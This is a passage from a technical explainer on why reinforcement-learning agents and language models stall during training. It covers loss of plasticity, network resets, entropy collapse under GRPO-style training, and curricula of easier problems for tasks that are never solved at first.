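With exact gradients and small steps, the strong form holds in general, not only for the ten-choice agent. Each update of the plain policy gradient leaves the average return at least as high as before, so training can't pass through policies with a lower return than the current one. Li and colleagues give (1 − γ)²/5 as a step size below which the return never falls for tabular softmax policies.

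But a low-reward region won't necessarily stop the agent. Agarwal and colleagues proved that with a tabular softmax policy and starting states that cover every situation, exact training reaches the best policy from any starting point, so in that setting there must always be a way around. To show that training will get stuck, one has to show that reward dips along every available path, as it does for the two agents who choose a or b. Finding one such path isn't enough, and nobody can check them all for a large network.

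The ten-choice agent needed a streak of lucky batches to get across with sampled gradients, but a single update is sometimes enough, even where every path dips in reward. Suppose the two agents each choose a only 1% of the time and learn by the sampled natural gradient, with a step size of 0.05 and their average reward as the baseline. The first time either agent chooses a, the other will choose b in about 199 cases out of 200, and the update will make the agent that chose a far less likely to do so again. In the remaining case both choose a, and the update raises each agent's probability of choosing a from 1% to about 62%. This takes them past the low-reward region, and the gradient then points towards the best policy.

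## Agents held back by their early training

The theorems about policy gradients apply to policies that training can always adjust. A neural network that has already trained for a long time may respond much less to further training. It can fail to learn even from records of good behaviour, so its score stops rising although the reward and data are adequate. Its learning curve then looks the same as that of an agent at a local optimum.

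### Too many updates on early experience

Many agents store past experience in a replay buffer and train on samples from it. An agent can learn more from each step in the environment by making several updates per step, but it then trains repeatedly on its earliest, clumsiest behaviour. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) gave the name primacy bias to a tendency to overfit early experience in a way that damages later learning.

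Their most extreme test used soft actor-critic (SAC), which trains a critic network to estimate the value Q of each action and an actor network to choose actions that the critic rates highly. The agent had to make a simulated four-legged robot run. It collected 100 data points, made 100,000 updates on them and then continued with the usual one update per step. After almost a million more steps it still had not recovered, while an agent without the extra updates learned normally.

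They then tested whether poor data or the network was to blame. An SAC agent that made nine updates per step performed badly. The researchers gave its buffer to a second agent with fresh weights and the same settings, and the second agent's returns quickly rose close to the best possible. The second agent also collected its own data, so the old experience might not have been enough by itself. But the first agent had also started with fresh weights, only without a full buffer. It had therefore gathered useful experience that its own network could not exploit.

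As a remedy, Nikishin and colleagues proposed resetting some or all of the network's layers to new random weights from time to time while keeping the buffer. (Go-Explore instead resets the game to a saved state.) The table shows the effect on SAC in ten simulated robot tasks when all weights are reset every 200,000 steps. The scores are averages of the middle half of the results, and the maximum is 1,000.

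| Updates per step | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 401 |
| 9 | 459 | 628 |
| 32 | 301 | 651 |
| 128 | 149 | 584 |
| 256 | 39 | 520 |

With one update per step, resets seem to have hurt performance, though the difference could be chance. Their benefit grew with the number of updates per step. On Atari games with only 100,000 steps of experience, resetting just the last of five layers raised another agent's score from 0.38 to 0.48, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is human level. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023) later used periodic resets in an agent that beat human scores on this benchmark after the equivalent of two hours of play. Keeping the buffer is essential, because when Nikishin and colleagues emptied it at each reset, the agents had to learn almost from scratch.

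In one of their tasks, the agent had to swing up a pole and earned a reward only for success. Without resets it learned nothing, even though the researchers found that about 2% of the episodes in its buffer had reached the goal. The agent was failing to learn from success, which would have been easy to mistake for a sampling failure. With resets, it learned a nearly optimal policy.

### Value estimates that grow out of control

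In *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024) repeated the over-training experiment on a simpler task and found a more specific cause. SAC trains its critic towards a target that includes the critic's own estimate for the next action. If the critic overrates an action that is missing from the data, the actor chooses that action, the target rises and the estimate rises with it. New experience would correct the error, but the agent gets none while it trains on a fixed batch.

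In these tasks the reward is at most 1 per step and γ is 0.99, so the true value of an action can't exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The critics' estimates started at a reasonable level and then grew to extreme values. Agents that made more updates on the first batch took longer to start learning afterwards, but many eventually learned. Hussing and colleagues then rescaled the critic's last layer of features to a fixed length. With this change, an agent that had made 100,000 updates on its first data began learning immediately afterwards, without a reset.

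They doubt that overfitting is the explanation, because an overfitted critic would be accurate on the data it had seen, and these critics were not. In ordinary training with 32 updates per step, the estimates also diverged at arbitrary times, not only early on. Under either explanation, the fault lay in how the network learned, but "primacy bias" may be a misleading name for part of what Nikishin and colleagues found, although resets still gave some extra benefit after the repair.

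### Loss of plasticity

Researchers now usually call this problem loss of plasticity, a decline in a network's ability to fit new targets. Reinforcement learning constantly produces new targets because the data change whenever the policy does. According to the 2024 survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, researchers have shifted their focus from early overfitting towards causes they can measure inside the network.

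In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection* (2023), Nikishin, Oh and colleagues isolated the effect by removing exploration. They trained an agent on the Atari game Up'n Down and saved its policy every 10 million frames. They then trained a separate network on fixed data to predict the returns of each saved policy in turn. This network took longer and longer to fit each new policy, while a network that started afresh each time fitted all of them.

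One proposed cause is dormant units. A common type of artificial neuron outputs zero whenever its input is negative. If that happens for nearly all inputs, the neuron contributes almost nothing and receives almost no gradient, so training can't easily revive it. Another proposed cause is growing weights. In networks with normalisation layers, doubling the weights leaves the output unchanged but halves the gradient. *SingularClip* (2026) explains that weight growth therefore shrinks the effective learning rate until learning stalls.

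Weight growth is a disputed marker, though. *Load Balancing Neurons* (2026) points out that dormant units receive no gradient, so nothing counteracts a standard penalty on large weights, and their weights shrink. A network can therefore have small weights because much of it is inactive.

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) ran the largest set of experiments, in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*. They trained image classifiers on thousands of tasks in a row, each of which was to tell two kinds of object apart. Networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th they did about as well as a linear model or worse, even though the tasks had not become harder.

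They found the same decline in reinforcement learning. A simulated ant learned to walk with PPO while the floor's friction changed every 2 million steps, and it adapted less well each time. PPO also failed when the friction stayed constant. Its average return rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and by 20 million steps the ant failed in every episode. Most of the network's units had gone dormant and its weights had grown steadily. Since the ant had already found a better policy and lost it, a local optimum in the reward can't explain the collapse.

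Their remedy, continual backpropagation, replaces a few little-used units at a time. It rates each unit by

|output of the unit| × (sum of the absolute values of its outgoing weights)

averaged over recent inputs. The lowest-rated unit gets new random incoming weights, and its outgoing weights become zero so that it doesn't disturb what the network has learned. In one image network, this replaced about one unit in the last layer every 200 updates. Together with a small penalty on large weights, it let the ant keep improving for all 50 million steps. *Calibrated Partial Resets* (2026) reports a similar pattern over 400 million steps in simulated robots: without such replacements, dormancy accelerated at about the time returns began to fall.

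Testing networks on abrupt task changes may exaggerate how much plasticity they usually lose. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) found less plasticity loss when tasks changed gradually. Larger networks keep their plasticity longer, but *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) concludes from experiments on GPT-style models that size delays the loss without preventing it.

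### Was it the network or the randomness?

In *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues offer a different explanation of the ant's collapse. PPO draws each joint command from a bell curve. The network chooses the mean, and training also adjusts the standard deviation, σ. The researchers prove, under some technical assumptions, that as σ shrinks, the gradient grows at least in proportion to 1/σ, and the curvature of the objective in proportion to 1/σ². If σ halves, the curvature is about four times as large, so a step size that used to be safe can wreck the policy.

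When Grieco and colleagues reran the ant experiment, σ collapsed together with the reward. The remedies that worked, the penalty on large weights and continual backpropagation, both kept σ higher. The researchers then trained PPO with neither remedy but set σ to the values from a run with the weight penalty. This earned a reward of roughly 4,000, about the same as that run. Letting σ shrink as usual and reducing the step size to match also prevented the collapse, but the reward levelled off at little more than 2,000.

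A treatment that acts on the weights can therefore work by keeping the agent's behaviour varied. The result shows that when a treatment changes several things at once, its success is weak evidence about the cause. Damage to the network is still a possible cause, because a larger σ may prevent that damage.

### Language models after heavy fine-tuning

Before starting reinforcement learning, developers often train a language model to imitate worked solutions, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Too much of it can leave less room for reinforcement learning to improve the model. In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics for either 2 or 32 passes through the data, then trained both versions with GRPO. The table gives average percentage scores on mathematics and other benchmarks.

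| Starting model | Before GRPO | After GRPO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 passes | 9.1 | 17.0 | 7.9 |
| 32 passes | 10.0 | 14.9 | 4.9 |
| 32 passes, then repaired | 5.4 | 17.5 | 12.1 |

Liu and colleagues repaired the model by averaging every weight with its value in the base model, then restoring the original values of the small share of neurons that contributed most to overconfident predictions. This nearly halved the score before reinforcement learning, but training more than made up the difference. Averaging alone was enough to reach a score of 17.0.

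Liu and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to lost plasticity. They found that the model with 32 passes had larger gradients during GRPO, yet its weights moved less. But that model also had fewer successes to learn from. On one mathematics test, it solved 15.8% of problems in a single attempt, against 15.2% for the other model, but only 27.0% against 30.5% when both had several attempts. The repair made the model's answers more varied again, so better exploration could explain some of the recovery.

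The effect was also less consistent in a second experiment, where an 8-billion-parameter model handled simulated customer-service requests. After reinforcement learning, the heavily fine-tuned model scored lower on retail tasks (70.3% against 78.3%) but higher on airline tasks (19.9% against 16.1%). None of these models was completely stuck, and the repair brought the retail score back up to 77.0%.

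### Resets as a diagnostic test

If an ordinary reset fixes an agent, the reward may still have been what held it back, because the reset changes the agent's behaviour as well as its network. Suppose the agent with ten choices has settled on doing nothing because of the penalties, and a reset happens to return it to p = 0.7. The slope is positive there, so the agent learns to collect the prize even though the penalties haven't changed.

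The 2023 experiments by Nikishin and colleagues avoid this problem. Plasticity injection freezes the last layers of the network and adds two identical copies with fresh weights, one of which can learn:

new output = old layers (frozen) + copy A (learning) − copy B (frozen)

The copies cancel each other out at first, so the agent behaves exactly as before. The number of trainable weights also stays the same. If the agent then improves while an unmodified version of it does not, the old layers were probably limiting it, since the game and its rewards are unchanged.

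Nikishin and colleagues tested plasticity injection on 57 Atari games with a variant of the deep Q-network, using three runs per game and sorting the results by eye. They saw consistent improvement in 12 games, minor improvement in 18, almost no effect in 24 and harm in three. In Phoenix, the agent had stopped improving, and injection doubled its final score. A researcher looking only at the original learning curve might well have called the plateau a local optimum.

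In Assault, injection did not help an agent stuck at around 2,800 points. The researchers watched a recording of a better player and saw that enemies start arriving from the sides at about that score. The agent had learned to shoot only upwards, because shooting left or right had been useless until then. Injection also had almost no effect in games including Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall!, as one would expect if the agent had few or no rewards to learn from.

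However, the network may still be the cause when resetting it doesn't help. In tasks with a simulated dog, Hussing and colleagues found that SAC with resets did no better than random behaviour, but the same algorithm learned well once they rescaled the critic's features. Resets had failed because each new network developed the same problem before the agent earned any reward.

Loss of plasticity could therefore explain some reported local optima, especially when an agent stalls after long training even though its data already contain better behaviour. It may account for part of the gap Berseth measured between agents' best episodes and what they learned. It might also have contributed to the failures of Yan and colleagues' robots, since the minimum on σ that fixed them could have kept the updates stable as well as making the robots explore. But the reward probably contributed too, at least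 on the tightrope, where clumsy walking earned less than standing still.

It can't explain the traps in small problems with exact gradients, such as Ahmed and colleagues' grid or the two agents choosing a or b, because the policy there has no neurons to go dormant. It also doesn't fit Tao and colleagues' predator-prey experiment well, because the versions that agents learned differed only in the penalty from the versions they failed to learn.

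## Entropy collapse in the training of language models

An agent needs varied attempts to learn from, even when its network can still learn. Language models often stop producing them early in reinforcement learning. The policy's entropy can fall close to zero within a few hundred updates, and scores level off at about the same time. Researchers call this entropy collapse, and some describe the result as a local optimum. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that much of the drop in entropy comes from details of the update rule, and that a collapsed model has mostly stopped trying alternatives.

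### How success narrows the search

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its policy assigns a probability to every possible next token. Researchers usually report the entropy of this distribution, averaged over all tokens and calculated with natural logarithms.

Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem by method A in 90% of its attempts and by method B in the other 10%. With GRPO and groups of eight attempts, 57% of groups contain at least one attempt by method B. If A works more often at first, training makes A more likely. Once the model uses A 99% of the time, only 8% of groups contain B, and at 99.9% fewer than 1% do. Training is then very unlikely to reinforce B, even if B would have worked better after some practice.

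The attempts in each group also become more alike, so in more groups they all succeed or all fail, which gives no training signal. Even when a group has mixed results, the policy learns less from it, because the entropy limits the size of the policy gradient (*Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective*, 2026). The same limit caused the single-choice plateaus.

### Why entropy usually falls

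Raising a token's probability doesn't always lower entropy. It depends on how likely the token already was:

| | Training raises its probability | Training lowers its probability |
|---|---|---|
| Likely token | entropy falls | entropy rises |
| Unlikely token | entropy rises | entropy falls |

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, combine the four cases in one formula. Entropy is minus the sum of π(a) × log π(a). After a small update it changes by about minus the sum of (change in π(a)) × log π(a), because the changes in probability add up to zero. In a softmax policy, π(a) changes by π(a) times the amount by which the change in the score of a exceeds the average change. Putting these together gives

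change in entropy ≈ −Cov(log π(a), change in the score of a)

The covariance is positive when the two quantities tend to be high together. Under the natural policy gradient, each score changes by the step size η times the advantage, so

change in entropy ≈ −η × Cov(log π(a), A(a))

The plain policy gradient has π(a) × A(a) in place of A(a).

If the model chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 90% and 10% at some point in a solution, the entropy there is 0.325. The table shows one natural-gradient update with a step size of 0.1 and a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

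| Which token leads to a right answer | Advantage of the likely token | Advantage of the unlikely token | Covariance | New entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the likely one | +0.1 | −0.9 | +0.198 | 0.306 |
| Only the unlikely one | −0.1 | +0.9 | −0.198 | 0.345 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.325 |

Entropy therefore falls whenever the model's confident choices tend to be right, which is usually true of a model that already has some skill. When Cui and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO, the covariance stayed positive throughout and was larger on easy problems than on hard ones. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) tested the formula by comparing successive saved versions of models from 11 training runs. The covariance correctly predicted whether entropy would rise or fall in 42 of 44 cases, with a median error of about 13% in the size of the change.

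A very small share of tokens causes most of the entropy collapse. At the first training step, Cui and colleagues measured an average covariance of 0.003 across all tokens, but 5.7 across the top 0.02%.

### The fitted relation between entropy and score

Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program can check. They used no entropy bonus and no penalty for drifting from a reference model. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in score came in the first 200 of 2,400 updates. By update 800, the figures were 94% and 93%.

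Within each run, the test score R followed the entropy H closely:

R = −a × e^H + b

The constants a and b depend on the model and the training data. When entropy reaches zero, e^H is 1, so the formula predicts a ceiling of b − a. With invented values of a = 20 and b = 60, the ceiling is 40, and the predicted score is 27 at an entropy of 0.5 and 37.9 at 0.1. Little improvement is therefore possible once the model has lost most of its entropy.

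The formula was accurate within these settings. Cui and colleagues fitted it to the first 36 training steps for one family of models, then forecast the scores over the next 200 steps with an average error of 0.9 percentage points on mathematics and 1.2 on programming. On one model, GRPO and two other algorithms followed the same curve.

The predicted ceiling on the score is less certain than the curve fitted to these runs. In every run, entropy fell and the score rose, both quickly at first before levelling off. Two quantities that behave this way will often fit a simple formula whether or not one causes the other. Cui and colleagues say the relation may not be universal, since teams using other models or off-policy data saw different patterns. When Cui and colleagues later controlled entropy directly, they got better scores but found no relationship between the level of entropy they set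 and the score, although one would be expected if a model raised its score by losing entropy.

### Clipping and rare tokens

GRPO usually makes several updates on each batch of attempts. To keep the policy close to the one that generated the attempts, it uses clipping, a safeguard from PPO. For each token, GRPO divides the probability under the current policy by the probability under the old one. If a token has a positive advantage, it stops contributing to the gradient when this ratio exceeds 1.2. If it has a negative advantage, it stops contributing when the ratio falls below 0.8.

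This limit almost exclusively affects rare tokens. *DAPO* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives the example of two tokens with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.9. The first can rise only to about 0.012 per batch. The limit for the second is 1.08, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 1. In the researchers' training runs, the tokens that hit the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2.

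DAPO raises the upper limit on the ratio from 1.2 to 1.28, so a token with a probability of 1% can rise to 1.28% in one batch instead of 1.2%. Because these increases compound, a token that starts at 1% and grows as fast as the limit allows reaches 50% in about 16 batches instead of 22. DAPO keeps the lower limit at 0.8 because loosening it would let training push the probabilities of unlikely tokens to zero.

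The higher limit prevented the collapse, but it raised the score on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, only from 36% to 38%. All of DAPO's changes together raised the score from 30% to 50%. The largest gain, from 42% to 50%, came with the last change, which discards problems that the model solves on every attempt or on none and samples others instead. The researchers added the changes one after another, so the gain from each might have been different in another order.

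Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, varied both limits on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. Raising the upper limit to 1.28 made entropy rise during training. Loosening the lower limit to 0.72 caused the worst collapse, and tightening it to 0.88 made the collapse milder than with the usual settings. They also varied the number of updates per batch. More updates made entropy fall faster under the usual limits and rise faster under the higher upper limit. The extra updates also raised the training reward, but improved average scores on the mathematics tests by less than one percentage point.

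### Restraining a few tokens

The traditional remedy is an entropy bonus, but Cui and colleagues couldn't make one work well. Weights of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, and 0.01 made entropy explode. A weight of 0.005 kept entropy stable but didn't improve on other methods. A penalty for moving away from the original model also stabilised entropy but lowered the score.

They therefore tried to restrain only the few tokens with very high covariance. For each token they computed

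(log π − average log π) × (A − average A)

where the averages run over the whole batch. Their first method, Clip-Cov, picks a random 0.02% of tokens from those with a high value and leaves them out of the update. KL-Cov takes the tokens with the highest values and penalises the model for changing their probabilities. The table shows average scores on seven mathematics tests.

| Method | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
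|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| GRPO with DAPO's upper limit | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| GRPO with Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| GRPO with KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

When entropy had levelled off with plain GRPO, it was still more than ten times as high with KL-Cov. The larger model gained more, and its score on AIME 2024 rose from 21.8% to 36.8%. Cui and colleagues suggest that it had more unused ability from its earlier training. DAPO's higher limit helped early on, but training later became unstable.

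### Five versions of a search agent

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes entropy collapse in a 4-billion-parameter model that answered questions by searching for documents over several turns. In the first version, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. If every token were a choice between two options, the probability of the likelier option would have risen from about 95% to about 98.7%. The agent's attempts at each question became more alike, as did their rewards, and learning stalled, although the run did not crash and looked healthy from the outside.

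Versions two and three added an entropy bonus. Entropy still collapsed with a small bonus, and the agent produced incoherent text with a large one. Verma found no weight for the bonus that worked throughout training, and explains that the pressure on entropy changes while the weight stays fixed. Version four used DAPO's higher upper limit, which only delayed the collapse. In a test that ended after a few hundred steps, the collapse would appear to have been prevented.

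Version five kept the higher limit, dropped the bonus and added Clip-Cov. Entropy drifted down from about 0.73 to about 0.64 by step 750, and the agent kept improving. This version was the best of the five, but Verma's early tests used only about 36 questions, with a margin of error of 16 percentage points. When Verma repeated the tests with 500 questions, the best scores fell by 7 to 11 points.

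It isn't clear how much Clip-Cov contributed to this success. Version five's entropy was nearly four times version one's starting entropy, so it didn't simply preserve what the first version lost. Entropy also stayed up in a later run without Clip-Cov, but accuracy fluctuated. Something else in the later setup may therefore have prevented the collapse, and Clip-Cov may have made the learning steadier. The log is also coarse, because Verma recorded only the endpoints of each run and interpolated the curves between them.

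### Does low entropy hurt the final score?

The best evidence that preserving entropy improves performance comes from Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*. They trained models with 8 and 32 billion parameters on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent completes everyday tasks in simulated apps, and also trained the 8-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics. Training with GRPO reduced entropy by nearly 90%. Methods that kept entropy higher throughout training generally ended with better test scores, and those whose entropy collapsed early did much worse on AppWorld. Runs that differed in entropy only near the end had about the same scores. This would be expected if entropy matters because it helps the model discover solutions, since most discovery is over by then.

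In a second experiment, Petrenko and colleagues tested how well trained models could learn a new task, as distinct from how well they already performed. They continued training mathematics models on AppWorld and AppWorld models on mathematics. Models trained first with GRPO learned the second task poorly, while those that had kept their entropy learned it well. These results are averages over three runs per method. Petrenko and colleagues attribute the difference to lost exploration, but the comparison doesn't rule out that the first stage of training also damaged the network's ability to learn.

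Other researchers find that entropy is a poor guide to performance. Jin and colleagues correlated the two across the saved versions of their model, on a scale from −1 to 1:

| Test | Correlation of entropy with average score |
|---|---|
| Following instructions | +0.63 |
| AIME 2024 | +0.42 |
| MATH500 | +0.09 |
| AIME 2025 | +0.05 |
| AMC 2023 | −0.13 |
| Minerva (mathematics) | −0.15 |
| Programming | −0.89 |

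Over a training run, entropy tends to fall while skills improve, so the correlation for programming doesn't show that low entropy makes a model a better programmer. The results also vary too much for one to judge a model's progress from its entropy. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) lists further conflicting findings, including a study in which researchers trained a model for lower entropy and its performance improved, and asks whether there is any direct causal link between entropy and performance.

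Yu and colleagues suggest that the confusion arises because average entropy mixes useful and useless variety. They trained models of two sizes with six methods and found that tokens in failed attempts had higher entropy than tokens in successful ones in all 12 comparisons. Some of the entropy that training removes is therefore uncertainty about wrong answers. One method, GTPO, drove entropy almost to zero early in training, yet it raised the score on MATH500, a standard mathematics test, from 48.6% to 61.0% for the smaller model and from 36.0% to 71.0% for the larger one. However, the models trained with GTPO kept the fewest distinct ways of solving a problem. Yu and colleagues ran each method only once per size, so small differences between the methods mean little.

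These findings conflict less than they seem to. GTPO's scores on MATH500 were the lowest of the six methods for the smaller model and the second lowest for the larger, so early collapse was compatible with a large gain but not with the largest. Jin and colleagues also tried an entropy bonus that switches on only when entropy falls below its starting level and whose weight adjusts automatically. With this bonus, entropy dipped and then recovered, and accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising until it passed that of the collapsed run. Entropy at a given moment is therefore a poor guide to performance, but losing most of it early seems to limit how much a model improves.

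Jin and colleagues also trace the collapse mainly to tokens with positive advantages. This fits the covariance account, because a model mostly samples tokens that already have high probability. Training raises the probabilities of those tokens when an attempt succeeds, which sharpens the policy, and lowers them when an attempt fails, which spreads the policy out. Jin and colleagues controlled entropy by giving less weight to tokens with positive advantages, and the model's scores stayed competitive.

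Too much entropy also stalls training. According to *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control*, many remedies for entropy collapse let entropy drift too high after a few steps, which makes training unstable and hinders further gains. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) describes one way this can begin. If the gradients from failed attempts are large and point in much the same direction as those from successful ones, training lowers the probability of every attempt in the group, including the correct ones. The lost probability goes to answers that were neither sampled nor checked.

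Training can still fail with Clip-Cov. In one of Yu and colleagues' runs with it, accuracy on MATH500 fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps. The model's answers had grown until they hit the length limit, so nearly all of them failed. By then the problem was a sampling failure, because most updates contained no differences in reward to learn from, and the model never recovered.

### A barrier in the reward or a side effect?

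Petrenko and colleagues found that a change in rounding could remove entropy collapse, which suggests that the collapse isn't a barrier in the reward landscape. Training programs often store log-probabilities in a 16-bit number format called bfloat16. A token with a probability of 1% has a log-probability of −4.61, and near that value the format has steps of 1/32. The ratio that the program uses for clipping can therefore be wrong by about 3%. The errors also make the ratio slightly too high on average, because an upward error in the log-probability changes the ratio more than an equal downward error does. As a result, rare tokens with good results hit the upper clipping limit too soon and tokens with bad results hit the lower one too late, which is the opposite of what DAPO intends.

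Petrenko and colleagues removed the rounding and switched to a more precise 16-bit format for training. On AppWorld, with the same 8-billion-parameter model and reward, DAPO's entropy had collapsed before these changes but rose rapidly after them. They suggest that limited numerical precision may have caused some of the collapses reported earlier.

When rewards are random and unrelated to the answer, every policy earns the same on average, so the reward landscape is flat. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the upper clipping limit still lowers entropy in this case and the lower limit raises it. The paper also reports that adjusting the two limits prevents entropy collapse when models are trained on mathematics with ordinary rewards.

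Clipping and rounding don't explain all of the fall in entropy. The RLOO algorithm makes a single update on each batch, so the policy being updated is still the one that generated the attempts. In Petrenko and colleagues' experiments, policies trained with RLOO lost considerably less entropy than those trained with GRPO, but they can still lose some. By the covariance formula, making an already likely right answer more likely lowers entropy as well as raising the average reward. This part of the fall comes from the reward, and it isn't a fault in itself, since a model that has found the best answer should give it every time.

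Petrenko and colleagues also built two methods that steer entropy back to its starting level. ADAPO adjusts DAPO's upper limit between 1.2 and 1.32, raising it when entropy is too low. REPO changes the advantage instead:

new advantage = A − β × (log π − average log π)

Likely tokens receive less credit and unlikely ones more. The size of this adjustment is set by β, which the program repeatedly doubles while entropy is too low and halves while it is too high. In the 90–10 example where only the likely token is right, β = 0.46 would stop entropy from falling, but it would also reduce both advantages to zero, so the model would learn nothing from that choice. Preserving entropy can therefore hinder learning. The methods work because they control average entropy, so the model can still put nearly all its probability on one token in some places. REPO and ADAPO both scored higher than the algorithms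 they modify, GRPO and DAPO.

RLOO with the more precise number format achieved the best result, 79% on AppWorld's normal test and 71% on its harder one, using only the task reward and no entropy bonus. This is strong evidence that the update rule caused much of the apparent ceiling under GRPO.

These experiments don't rule out true local optima in language models, because nobody measured scores along a path from a collapsed policy to a better one, as Ahmed and colleagues did on their small grid. In the example with two methods, if B already works better than A, there is no low-reward region between them, and a collapsed model is on a plateau or has a sampling failure. If B works worse than A until the model has practised it, switching to B early would lower the score, so there is a low-reward region between them. The model could still avoid that region by improving at B while using it only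 occasionally, much as the agent in the tightrope problem learned to stay on the rope before it stepped onto it from the start. But the model has to keep trying B to improve at it, and training keeps making B rarer. Entropy collapse can therefore stop the model from avoiding the low-reward region, though it doesn't create that region.

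## Language models on tasks they never solve at first

On a hard enough task, a model fails every attempt from the start, unlike one whose entropy collapses after it has solved some problems. When every attempt fails, GRPO has no gradient, so longer training doesn't help. Researchers have still taken models from no successes to nearly perfect scores on a few such tasks, usually by first giving them something easier to succeed at.

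### Ten branches of ten nodes

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, used a path-finding puzzle on star graphs, which a program can generate at any size. A star graph has a centre with several branches, each a single chain of nodes. The model reads a list of connections and has to write out the path from the centre to the end of a given branch. One wrong node makes the whole answer wrong. In the hard version, the centre has ten branches and each path is ten nodes long.

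The chance of success falls sharply as the graph grows. Suppose a model picks a branch at random and then copies each following node correctly 60% of the time. On a graph with five branches and paths of five nodes, it succeeds with probability 0.2 × 0.6³, or about once in 23 attempts. On the hard graph, the probability is 0.1 × 0.6⁸, or about once in 600.

A model can also do worse than guessing. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model on graphs with 25 branches. Choosing a branch at random and following it correctly would solve about half of such graphs within 16 attempts, but the model solved none of 50. The paper's explanation is that the model put most of its probability on a wrong branch.

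Prakash and Buvanesh trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with four methods, three of them meant to help when rewards are rare. All four stayed at zero on the hard graphs.

Dr. GRPO is a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. It sampled five attempts per graph, and all of them failed, so the model had nothing to learn from.

To give credit to individual steps, **VinePPO** samples three continuations from the point before a step and three from the point after it. The step's advantage is the change in the success rate. If no continuation reaches the right answer, both rates are zero and so is the advantage. The continuations also made each update about five times slower, so Prakash and Buvanesh trained for about five times as long. In a different setting, *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that continuations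 took 91% of all generated tokens, and that none of four step-by-step rewards beat plain GRPO when given the same training time.

**Progress rewards** work similarly, but a second model, the prover, writes the continuations. The usual prover is the starting model with four tries, but it never solved the hard graphs either, so Prakash and Buvanesh substituted provers that could solve about 65% and 85% of them. These gave a non-zero advantage to at least half of the steps, but the model still learned nothing, and its answers often turned into repeated characters. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect the provers were too different from the model. A step that helps a capable prover may not help a model that can't continue from it.

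**Best-of-N fine-tuning** trains for at least one right answer in N attempts. Unlike GRPO, it still updates the model when everything fails. The weight on a failed attempt is

N × (1 − f^(N−1)) / (1 − f^N)

where f is the chance of failure. With N = 8, this approaches 7 as f approaches 1. The update pushes the model away from what it has just written without pushing it towards anything better. Even with the weights clipped at 3, the model ended up repeating characters on graphs with five branches of five nodes, which Dr. GRPO could learn. A stronger penalty for drifting from the original model prevented this, but the success rate stayed at zero.

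All four methods did learn graphs with three branches of three nodes, where the model started with about 20% success, so a simple programming error is an unlikely explanation.

### Which easy graphs helped

Prakash and Buvanesh then went back to Dr. GRPO and changed only the training problems, mixing easier graphs with the hard ones in equal proportions.

| Easier graphs in the mixture | Did the model learn the hard graphs? |
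|---|---|
| None | no |
| 5 branches, paths of 5 nodes | yes |
| 2 branches, paths of 5 nodes | no |
| 5 branches, paths of 2 nodes | no |
| All three kinds | yes |

A model trained only on graphs with five branches of five nodes already solved about 65% of the hard graphs, so the easier graphs had taught it most of what the hard task requires. At that rate, about 88% of groups of five contain both right and wrong answers, so most groups give GRPO a learning signal. This is good evidence that the original runs had a sampling failure.

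Prakash and Buvanesh attribute the transfer to skills, such as following a branch to its end without inventing nodes and then going back to try another. In the invented example above, increasing the accuracy per node from 60% to 98% raises success on the hard graph from one attempt in 600 to one in 12, even before the model learns to check several branches.

The easy graphs that didn't help could be solved with methods that don't carry over to the hard graphs. When the easy graphs had paths of two nodes, the model only had to look up a connection in the list, and it showed no sign of backtracking on the hard graphs. When they had two branches, it often checked only two branches of the hard graphs before answering. Stopping after two branches can't fully explain the failure, though, because checking two out of ten should find the right one about a fifth of the time, which would have been enough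 for GRPO to start learning. The model was probably also making other mistakes on the longer paths.

A developer who includes all three kinds doesn't have to know in advance which one will help. But the study covers only one small model and one kind of puzzle, and the model has to solve some of the easy problems at the start.

### Partial credit, then pass or fail

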